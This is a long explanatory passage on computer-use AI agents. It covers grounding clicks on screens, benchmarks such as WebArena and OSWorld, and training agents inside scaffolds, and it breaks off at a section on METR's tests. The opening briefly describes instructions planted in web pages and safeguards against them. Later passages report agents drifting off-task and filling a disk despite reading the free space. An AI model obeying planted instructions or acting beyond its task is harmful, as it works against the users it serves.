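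A web page or email on the screen can contain planted instructions, just as text from an untrusted tool can. Google's safeguards for Gemini 3.5 Flash can require the user to confirm sensitive actions, or can stop the task when they detect planted instructions, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

### Finding the right pixel

Grounding means finding where an intended element, such as the Save button, is on the screen. A model can plan a task perfectly and still fail because it clicks slightly to the left of the button.

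Scaffolds often shrink the screenshot before sending it to the model, then convert the model's coordinates back to the full screen:

x_screen = x_image × (screen width / image width)

The same formula with heights gives the vertical position. If the screen is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the image is 1,280 by 720, a click at (400, 300) in the image lands at (600, 450) on the screen. An icon 16 pixels wide on the screen is less than 11 pixels wide in the image, so a click six image pixels to the left or right of its centre misses it.

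Scaffolds can make grounding easier by giving the model something other than a plain picture.

| Input | How the model selects an element | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | Gives pixel coordinates | Small or crowded targets are easy to miss |
| Page structure | Names an element in the web page's code | The code can be very long, and only web pages have it |
| Accessibility tree | Picks from a list of elements with their types, names and positions | Many programs leave elements out or label them badly |
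| Numbered marks | Gives a number that the scaffold has drawn on the element | The scaffold has to find the elements first |

The accessibility tree exists mainly for screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind users. Its quality depends on how carefully the program's developers described each button and field. *Agent S* (2024), a scaffold for desktop tasks, combined the tree with a screenshot and used text recognition to add elements the tree had missed.

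Newer models depend less on such help. The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests whether a model can locate the right part of an interface. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* gives scores of 76.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol.

### WebArena and OSWorld

Live websites make poor tests because their content changes and many block automated visitors. *WebArena* (2023) avoided both problems by hosting its own versions of common types of website, including an online shop, a forum, a site for managing code, a content management system and a map. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan an efficient route and write it to a file in a code repository.

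WebArena has 812 tasks. When it was published, the best agent, which ran GPT-4, completed 14.4% of them, and people completed about 78%. People failed some tasks because of flaws in the benchmark. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), many of the original tasks are impossible, so researchers now often use WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks.

*OSWorld* (2024) extended this kind of test from the browser to a whole computer. The agent controls a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as a browser, an office suite, an image editor and a media player. Each of the 369 tasks starts from a prepared state and has its own script to check the outcome. For the slide task, a script can inspect the saved file, so it doesn't matter whether the agent used a menu or a keyboard shortcut. Many testers skip the eight tasks that need Google Drive and run the other 361.

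When the OSWorld benchmark launched, people solved 72.36% of its tasks and the best agent solved 12.24%, according to the *OSWorld* project page from XLANG Lab, the research group that built the benchmark.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each program. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, nearly double the score of the next best system with the same input. It succeeded 46% of the time on a test of booking flights. During one coding demonstration, it stopped working on the task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

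OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent followed in January 2025. It combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning on computer tasks, and it powered Operator, a product that used a web browser for the customer. OpenAI reported 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena, four times the best WebArena score of 2023.

In the same month, the Chinese company ByteDance published UI-TARS, a family of models trained end to end. A single network takes in the screenshot, reasons about the next step and outputs the coordinates, without a separate planner, text recogniser or accessibility tree. Agent S takes the opposite approach, using general models such as GPT-4o and dividing the work among modules for planning, memory and execution.

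| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at launch | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Agent S with GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS, 72 billion weights | 22.7% in 15 steps, 24.6% in 50 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
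| – | People | 72.4% |

The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from AIgazine, a technology site, which also reports that UI-TARS passed 40% by mid-2025. The figure for Fable 5 comes from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Yutori's copy of the official results. Yutori is a company that makes a rival agent.

The last two model scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because XLANG Lab kept revising the benchmark. Epoch AI highlights a major update in July 2025, which produced OSWorld-Verified. The improvement from 38% to 61% reflects repaired tasks as well as better agents, though repairs can hardly explain most of the rise from 15% to 86%.

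### What training and scaffolding each added

GPT-4o provides the closest comparison, because researchers tested it in two scaffolds and OpenAI trained an agent from the same model family. In OSWorld's baseline scaffold, with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, GPT-4o solved 11.2% of the tasks. Agent S, a more elaborate scaffold, gave it the same two kinds of input and raised the score by 9.4 points to 20.6%. OpenAI's trained agent, the Computer-Using Agent, scored 38.1% without an accessibility tree, which was 26.9 points above the baseline.

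The first of these differences isolates the effect of the scaffold fairly well, although Agent S added text recognition, planning, web searches and a memory of earlier tasks all at once, so the total doesn't show which of them helped. The second isolates the effect of training much less well. OpenAI ran its agent in its own scaffold, with far more steps than the early baselines had, and did not publish how the underlying weights differed from those of the public GPT-4o. More steps alone can raise a score considerably, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 14.9% to 22.0%. But even if the extra steps accounted for ten points of the OpenAI agent's score, training would still have added more than Agent S did.

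With at most 15 steps, UI-TARS scored 22.7%, two points more than Agent S with GPT-4o. The standard error of such a score on 369 tasks is about two points, so the single model ByteDance had trained performed roughly as well as Agent S, which combined a general model with several modules. The comparison doesn't show how many points the training added, because the two systems started from different models.

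Later versions of Agent S also made several complete attempts at a task and had a model choose one by comparing what happened in each. In late 2025 this raised Agent S3's score by about seven points over a single attempt. The gain came from scaffolding, but each attempt needs its own copy of the computer. The method does not suit tasks such as sending email from a person's own computer, because emails sent in the rejected attempts cannot be taken back.

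The official leaderboard now records whether an entry used an accessibility tree, wrote code or made several attempts. Fable 5 reached 86.0% without any of these. The top entry on the full leaderboard, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%. If both ran on the same model, the scaffold would account for only 4.2 points, less than half of what Agent S added to GPT-4o. Gains should also be smaller near the top of any benchmark, where few solvable tasks remain.

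*OSWorld 2.0* contains a more controlled test, in which the same Claude models worked with and without the option to output several actions per step. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks with the option and 18.5% without it. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 18.2% and 13.9%. With only 108 tasks, the standard error is nearly four points, so neither difference is good evidence that the option raises the success rate. But it clearly reduced the number of steps, from 191 to 103 per task for Opus 4.8.

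Companies increasingly change the model and the scaffold together, which makes such comparisons harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with an update to the Codex scaffold and says the two together complete web tasks 1.9 times faster than before. Google used to offer computer control through a separate Gemini 2.5 model and built it into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4% on OSWorld, against 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Google also made other changes between the two models.

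### Tasks that need no mouse

A high OSWorld score is limited evidence that an agent can use a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that many of the tasks don't require one. An agent limited to mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. For instance, it can resize 50 images with a single command instead of opening each file in an image editor. This approach is sensible, but it tests the command-line skills that coding benchmarks already measure.

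Models vary widely in how much of their work they do through code. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget for code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Opus 4.7 used 37% for these and 37% for the graphical interface. Two models with similar scores may therefore differ considerably in how well they use a mouse.

Scaffolds can widen this difference. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that gives its agent direct shell access on OSWorld 2.0 as well as a mouse and keyboard, while most official baselines have only a mouse and keyboard. If the agent scores higher than one of those baselines, some of the gain may come from using the shell instead of the screen rather than from better planning.

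Epoch AI also found that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions. In one task, for example, the model must duplicate two slides without being told whether to put each copy after its original or both copies at the end. Most tasks need fewer than ten actions and take people only a few minutes. In Epoch AI's view, a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux, which is well short of being a digital coworker.

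*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) is a harder version of OSWorld. Its tasks require an average of 9.2 subgoals, completed in order, across an average of 3.45 programs. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The model sometimes finished every subgoal and then continued with irrelevant actions for more than 50 steps.

### OSWorld 2.0 and the newest scores

The drop is far larger on OSWorld 2.0, where Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to follow a guide, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and look up employee details in an old report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and if the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user.

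The benchmark's strict score counts tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, weighted by importance. A task has about 27 checkpoints. If they had equal weight, an agent that missed one would get 96% partial credit and no strict credit.

| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
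| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, at launch | 54.8% | 20.6% |

Except for the launch score, these figures come from leaderboards kept by Steel, which provides browsers for agents, and from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Simular, which developed Agent S, built Sai and also helped create the benchmark.

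The ranking is approximate because the models were not all tested in the same way. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that works offline. Scores can differ even for the same model. Yutori lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7%, while OpenAI's announcement gives 65.7%.

Fable 5.1's two scores still show that its failures cluster in certain tasks. If an agent passed each of 27 equal checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would complete a whole task only about 0.1% of the time (0.779^27 ≈ 0.001), but Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks.

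For the newest models, OpenAI emphasises Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks that agents can carry out using both a graphical interface and a terminal. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 59.3%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which implies about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Claude Fable 5.2. But graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, so these scores depend less on skill with a screen than OSWorld scores do.

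### Seeing and keeping track

Models still make surprising mistakes about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly on all four tries.

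*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, also identifies perception as a major source of failure. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to visual perception, 41% to failures to infer something the image does not directly show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

Neither benchmark tests computer use. Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools, so that a scaffold could not affect the result, and they selected questions that at least one model had got wrong. The 73% is a share of the errors on those questions, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to misread a screen. Unlike a model in these tests, a computer-use agent may also see from the next screenshot that a click went wrong and try again. Still, in a task with hundreds of screenshots, even a rare kind of misreading has many chances to occur.

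On long computer tasks, other weaknesses now seem to matter more than inaccurate clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to lost constraints, missed updates, guesses where the agent should have asked, and unchecked results. All the models it analysed spent less than 7% of their budget on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In one audio-mixing task, an agent correctly read that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free disk space, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of files and filled the disk.

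## Training a model to act inside a scaffold

Many failures on long tasks come from bad habits, such as repeating an action that has no effect or reporting a result without checking it. Developers can discourage these habits with prompts and automatic checks in the scaffold, and they can also train the model to avoid them. The published results for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS don't isolate the effect of such training. Studies of open-weight models come closer to isolating it, because researchers can download and train these models themselves and test them in the same scaffold before and after training.

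### Imitating successful attempts

Imitation training makes the model's outputs in a recorded trajectory more likely. The loss for one trajectory is

L = −Σ log P(a_t | c_t)

where a_t is the model's output at step t, including any reasoning and tool call, and c_t is everything in the context before it. If the model gives the recorded output a probability of 0.2, that step adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 reduces this to 0.22.

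Tool results are part of the context c_t, but developers mask them, leaving their tokens out of the loss. In the failing discount test example, training makes the right edit more likely after the test's output, but it doesn't teach the model to predict that output. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write results that only the scaffold should supply.

Developers can also mask bad steps. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) masked every output that caused a formatting error. They kept the error in the context so the model could learn to recover from it without learning to make it.

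The trajectories may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. A model trained to imitate them becomes more likely to repeat everything in them, including mistakes, so developers usually collect many attempts and keep only those that pass the task's tests. This filter can still keep attempts that contain wasted steps or a lucky guess, and it discards failed attempts even if only the last step was wrong.

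### Learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning can use the failures as well. In a common method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and a program gives each attempt a reward R, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The advantage of attempt i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

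Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the model's tokens more likely in the two successful attempts and less likely in the six failed ones, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so each success has more influence when successes are rare.

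The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. An agent that finds the right file and then makes a bad edit therefore becomes less likely to find the file next time, unless other attempts correct for this. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Varying the scaffold during training can help a model learn from tasks it fails on every attempt. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had the model retry such tasks in several variants of its original scaffold. If some retries succeeded, the model could learn from the difference between the successful and failed attempts. The trained model did better than one trained only in the original scaffold, even when both ran in the original scaffold.

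### Trained agents from 2023 to 2025

The original ReAct paper showed that small models used the loop much better after fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with other models and only 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories on HotpotQA. *AgentTuning* (Aohan Zeng and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, trained models on agents' trajectories recorded as conversations. It had the broader aim of preparing models for unfamiliar agent tasks while preserving their general abilities.

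Training coding agents required tasks with working test environments. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 such tasks from open-source Python projects, which took about 200 hours of human work. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks in OpenHands, an open-source coding scaffold, and kept 491 successful trajectories. Golubev and colleagues used a scaffold modelled on SWE-agent and relied on their own model rather than a stronger one. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks, trained it to imitate the 6,548 successful attempts, and then applied reinforcement learning.

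The scores below are percentages of questions answered or problems solved. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 500 GPT-4 trajectories | HotpotQA | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 500 GPT-4 trajectories | HotpotQA | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 trajectories from stronger models | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 20.6 |
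| Qwen2.5-72B | 6,548 of its own trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4 | 20.5 |
| The same model, continued | Reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5 | 39.0 |

Their developers had already trained all of these models to follow instructions or chat, so the gains measure what training on trajectories added to ordinary post-training.

In the HotpotQA experiment, only the models without fine-tuning had example trajectories in their prompts. Fine-tuning replaced this part of the scaffold and cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. The fine-tuned model was also less affected by a faulty tool. When half of the searches returned nothing, its score fell by 5.6 points, compared with 10.6 for the prompted model. The Llama models could not learn the format from only 100 or 200 trajectories.

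Part of the improvement in the coding agents came from removing basic errors. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got stuck repeating an action on 29.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Pan and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made such loops rarer. Qwen2.5-72B's main problem was badly formatted commands that the scaffold couldn't execute. But better formatting can hardly explain all of its later improvement. After both kinds of training, it solved 39.0% of the problems on a single attempt, whereas the original model had solved only 31.0% even with ten attempts at each.

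Scaffolding still helped a trained model. Pan and colleagues had their agent make several attempts at each problem and used a second trained model to pick one. This raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0%, a gain of 11.4 points, while fine-tuning had added 13.6.

### A more informative scaffold, before and after training

These experiments kept the scaffold fixed. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, varied it too, using ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. They turned the game's actions into tool calls and built three scaffolds:

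- The basic scaffold describes each tool in one line and returns only the plain result of each action.
- The middle one also lists, after every step, which tools the agent can currently use.
- The fullest one adds detailed tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

Before any further training, scaffolds that supplied more information helped all three tested models, and helped the strongest, GPT-5 Mini, the most. On chores that involve moving two objects, GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 17.1% in the basic scaffold to 61.0% in the fullest one, while the two small Qwen models almost always failed in every scaffold. Extra information can help a strong model more than a weak one because the model still has to plan with it.

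Most of this advantage remained after reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-weight model trained with GRPO in the fullest scaffold beat a 7-billion-weight model trained the same way in the basic one by 14.1 points. Adding the information only after training gave results up to 22.5 points worse than training with it. The next table shows success rates for the 3-billion model, trained with a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps.

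| Training | Tested in the middle scaffold | Tested in the fullest scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold only | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Basic scaffold, then a short period in the test scaffold | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| Test scaffold from the start | 83.2% | 82.1% |

The short period used 20% of the original training budget. It closed more than half of the gap for the fullest scaffold but little of it for the middle one.

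Kim and colleagues then changed the tools but kept the chores the same. Renaming the tools caused a limited drop in performance. In a stronger test, they merged 13 tools into 5, so that a call such as Go(receptacle="drawer 1") became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1"). The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the basic scaffold completed only 2.7% of chores with the merged tools, compared with 13.5% before training, so training had made it worse at following the new instructions.

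The fullest scaffold protected against this much better. With the step-by-step variant of GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model trained in it fell from 86.9% to 69.6%, while the one trained in the basic scaffold lost 47.8 points. In the basic scaffold, 81.2% of that model's calls were invalid, often because it invented a tool name such as "GoToLocation". However, the list of usable tools came from the game's simulator, and few real environments can supply such a list.

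### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

Changing the whole scaffold can cause similar losses. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open coding models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. OpenCode is an open-source coding scaffold for the command line.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
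| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, trained from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model was trained on OpenHands trajectories and lost 29 points when run in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, also trained on OpenHands trajectories, lost 44 points in OpenCode, but mainly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls. Training on a mixture of formats didn't reliably prevent such losses, since Nex-N1 was trained that way and still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent.

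Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates this dependence on the scaffold, because the scores of what they call the untrained base models vary less. But neither is a base model, since Alibaba had already post-trained both. Their scores also vary considerably. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score, whereas the Nebius model lost 59%. The fine-tuned models' scores vary more in percentage points partly because they have more points to lose.

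Comparing each model with its score before training in the same scaffold is more revealing. Training raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. It helped in all four, but the gain was about three-quarters smaller in mini-SWE-agent, the least similar scaffold, than in OpenHands. This doesn't hold for every model, since SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). These comparisons are approximate because most of the OpenHands scores come from other publications.

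Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models had learned one scaffold's way of planning, including when to stop exploring and how to divide the work. To test this, they trained another Qwen model on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code, each of which began with an explicit plan. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, which it hadn't been trained on. The OpenCode gain is small enough to be chance. The experiment had no comparison group trained on Claude Code trajectories without plans, so it doesn't show that the plans caused the gains.

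### A theory of fit between model and scaffold

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, offer a more general explanation. They consider reinforcement learning that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. For two possible actions a and b, the best model under this objective satisfies

τ log(P(a) / P(b)) = F(a) − F(b)

where τ is the strength of the penalty and F is an action's score, which combines its long-term value in the scaffold with its probability under the reference model. If τ is 0.1 and one click scores 0.1 higher than another, the best model chooses it about 2.7 times as often. A fully trained model thus carries its scaffold's ranking of actions in its probabilities, although it contains none of the scaffold's code.

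How well a model does in a scaffold then splits into two parts:

return = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best return that any model could get in the scaffold. The mismatch is the return this model loses by choosing differently from the best model. The equation is true by definition. Researchers can estimate the mismatch from the model's choices because it adds up the differences between the model's action probabilities and the best ones over the states the model visits. Training in a fixed scaffold can reduce only the mismatch, while a new scaffold can change both the mismatch and the ceiling.

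Mu and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-weight Qwen model on simple web tasks, where they could compute the best behaviour exactly. In one test they reversed the order in which each observation listed the instruction, page and available actions. The best action never changed and the ceiling stayed at 0.438, but the mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484 and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A larger model might be less sensitive, but the test shows that a trained model can fail in a new scaffold that is no harder to use.

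Another scaffold let the model make two clicks in one step. This raised the performance ceiling slightly, but the model did worse at first because it had been trained on single clicks. After further training in the new scaffold, it outperformed both its earlier version and a copy given the same amount of training in the old one. Mu and colleagues continued training in nine cases where a new scaffold had initially hurt the model. The model ended up better than before in all seven cases where the new scaffold had a higher ceiling, but gained nothing in the two where the ceiling was lower. A developer who tests a new scaffold only on an existing model may therefore reject one that would have been better after training.

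The evidence for realistic coding agents is more limited. Mu and colleagues estimated the ceiling and the mismatch for five coding scaffolds, using a stronger model in place of the unknown best one. Subtracting the mismatch from the ceiling ranked the scaffolds in the same order as their accuracy, which neither measure did alone. But the estimates came from only three tasks, and the error margins for neighbouring scaffolds overlapped.

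### Moving a scaffold's gains into the weights

If a model learns its scaffold's preferences in training, developers might use an elaborate scaffold to produce good trajectories, train the model on them and then remove the scaffold. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tested this on DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which agents plan multi-day trips and a program scores the plans from 0 to 1. They had another model improve the scaffold automatically, then collected trajectories in the improved scaffold. They kept the best 82 for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and the best 98 for a 9-billion-weight one, and fine-tuned each model on its own set. The table gives average scores on 72 tasks not used in training.

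| Model and scaffold | 4 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original scaffold | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Original model, improved scaffold | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained model, original scaffold | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Trained model, improved scaffold | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Both trained models did about as well in the original scaffold as the untrained ones did in the improved scaffold. Differences below about 0.035 are within the noise, as are differences below about 0.05 when comparing with the smaller model's score in the second row. As a control, Tian and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same trajectories with the outputs shuffled. This model scored 0.227 below the original model, so the gain depended on what the trajectories contained.

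The ceiling in the paper's title concerns the kind of failure a better scaffold can fix. An undelivered plan scores zero, so

score = share of tasks with a plan × average score of those plans

The smaller model often got stuck in loops, and the improved scaffold raised the share of tasks for which the model delivered a plan from 55% to 90%. However, delivering more plans can't raise the score above the plans' average quality. Improving the scaffold gave no measurable gain for three other small models whose plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17. Training could improve the plans, and for the 9-billion-parameter model, which already delivered almost every plan, it cut failures that occurred only because the plan was poor from 28% to 5% of attempts.

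The same method failed on WebArena-Lite, the set of 165 web tasks. The improved scaffold raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on unseen tasks from 25.6% to 34.4%, mostly because it kept the last two web pages in the context instead of one. Models trained on the resulting trajectories scored 21.6% and 23.1% in the original scaffold, no better than the untrained model after allowing for noise. Training can teach a model to check its work, but the model still can't read a page that the scaffold has removed. Tian and colleagues infer that training can reproduce the gains from changing what the model writes, but not the gains from changing what it sees. This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on one benchmark of each kind.

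In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) addressed the further problem that an elaborate scaffold may have tools the final one lacks. They ran a 9-billion-weight Qwen model in a minimal scaffold with only a command line, while GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each output before the scaffold executed it. Using guidance from a specialised scaffold, the reviewer rewrote bad outputs as commands the minimal scaffold could run. For example, if the model was about to finish too early, the reviewer could substitute a command that checked the result. They then trained the model on the corrected trajectories and removed the reviewer and its guidance. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed or, for AppWorld, the percentage of three-task groups completed.

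| Benchmark | Original model, minimal scaffold | Original model, specialised scaffold | Trained model, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Tasks across several apps (AppWorld) | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Chemical synthesis (USPTO) | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

Each benchmark had at most 100 tasks or groups, each run once, so the difference between 41.7% and 44.3% could be due to chance, although the rise from 23.3% is too large to be explained that way. The trained model used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the original model did in the specialised scaffold, because its input no longer included long instructions and tool descriptions at every step.

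The exception was chemistry, where training recovered only 18 of the 26 points that the specialised scaffold had added. That scaffold supplied knowledge about reactions and a tool for checking molecules. Ye and colleagues also found that their method doesn't directly transfer context management, because compaction happens outside the model's outputs.

How the trajectories were produced mattered more than how often they succeeded. Ye and colleagues compared trajectories from several sources on the chemistry tasks, using all 500 attempts from each, successful or not.

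| Source of the trajectories | Success rate of the trajectories | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal scaffold | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Small model, with a reviewer that knew the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Small model, with a reviewer that had no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Small model, with a reviewer using the scaffold's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

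Training the small model to directly imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the specialised scaffold reduced its score from 12% to 3%, because the small model kept calling tools that the minimal scaffold didn't have. The reviewer that knew the answers steered attempts to success without showing a method that the small model could repeat.

### Why the gains do not simply add

If scaffolding and training contributed independently, using both would add the sum of their separate gains. In Tian and colleagues' results, the improved scaffold alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 0.133 and training alone raised it by 0.126, a sum of 0.259. Using both raised it by 0.215, and noise could explain the shortfall. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the separate gains were 0.119 and 0.131, but using both added only 0.126, about half their sum.

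For the larger model, the gain can't be divided uniquely between the scaffold and training. Either change alone was enough to reach about the same score, so whichever comes first gets nearly all the credit. If a developer improves the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to contribute 0.119 and training only 0.007. If the developer trains the model first, training appears to contribute 0.131 and the scaffold appears to lower the score slightly.

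In other cases, the gains from scaffolds and training depend on each other. The ALFWorld models benefited most from the informative scaffolds when they had trained in those scaffolds, and the two-click scaffold became an advantage only after further training. Zhang and colleagues found that a scaffold variant that beat the original early in training could do worse than it later, as the model learned. A measured gain from either a scaffold or training therefore applies to the combination of scaffold, model and training stage that researchers tested.

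## METR's tests of post-training against scaffolding

METR's 2023 study had found only weak evidence that post-training makes better agents. In March 2024, METR reported a comparison of the effects of post-training and scaffolding on OpenAI's GPT-4. It ran agents on the base model and two post-trained versions, all in the same simple scaffold, and then tried to improve the newer post-trained version's results with better scaffolding.

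### One base model and four scaffolds

The two post-trained versions were the original March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so a better score might have come from better pretraining. The base model could not follow instructions reliably, so its prompt also included a demonstration of an agent at work.

The four scaffolds roughly retrace a year of METR's own development.

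| Scaffold | Main features |
|---|---|
| Basic | A short prompt, a text format for actions, and tools for running shell commands and Python |
| Chat | OpenAI's chat format, with function calling instead of actions in plain text |
| All tools | More tools, for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images, with adjusted prompts and fewer technical faults |
| All tools with a reward model | Eight possible actions at every step, from which a trained model picks one |

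METR trained the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the agent's own model on human ratings of 8,947 actions. At each step, the scaffold samples eight actions and executes the one the reward model scores highest. As with choosing among complete attempts, the benefit depends on how accurately the reward model scores actions.

The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. METR ran every task in the smaller families three times, which gave those families more weight. The shares below are calculated from METR's list of families.

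| Kind of task | Tasks | Share of the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and computer systems | 41 | 36% | Repair a faulty server, build a small web service |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2% | Solve a beginner's hacking challenge |
| AI research | 1 | 1% | Fine-tune an image model on photos of food |
| Questions and reasoning | 151 | 61% | Answer GAIA questions, estimate unknown quantities |

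Nobody had used these tasks to develop the agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much.

### What raised GPT-4's success rate

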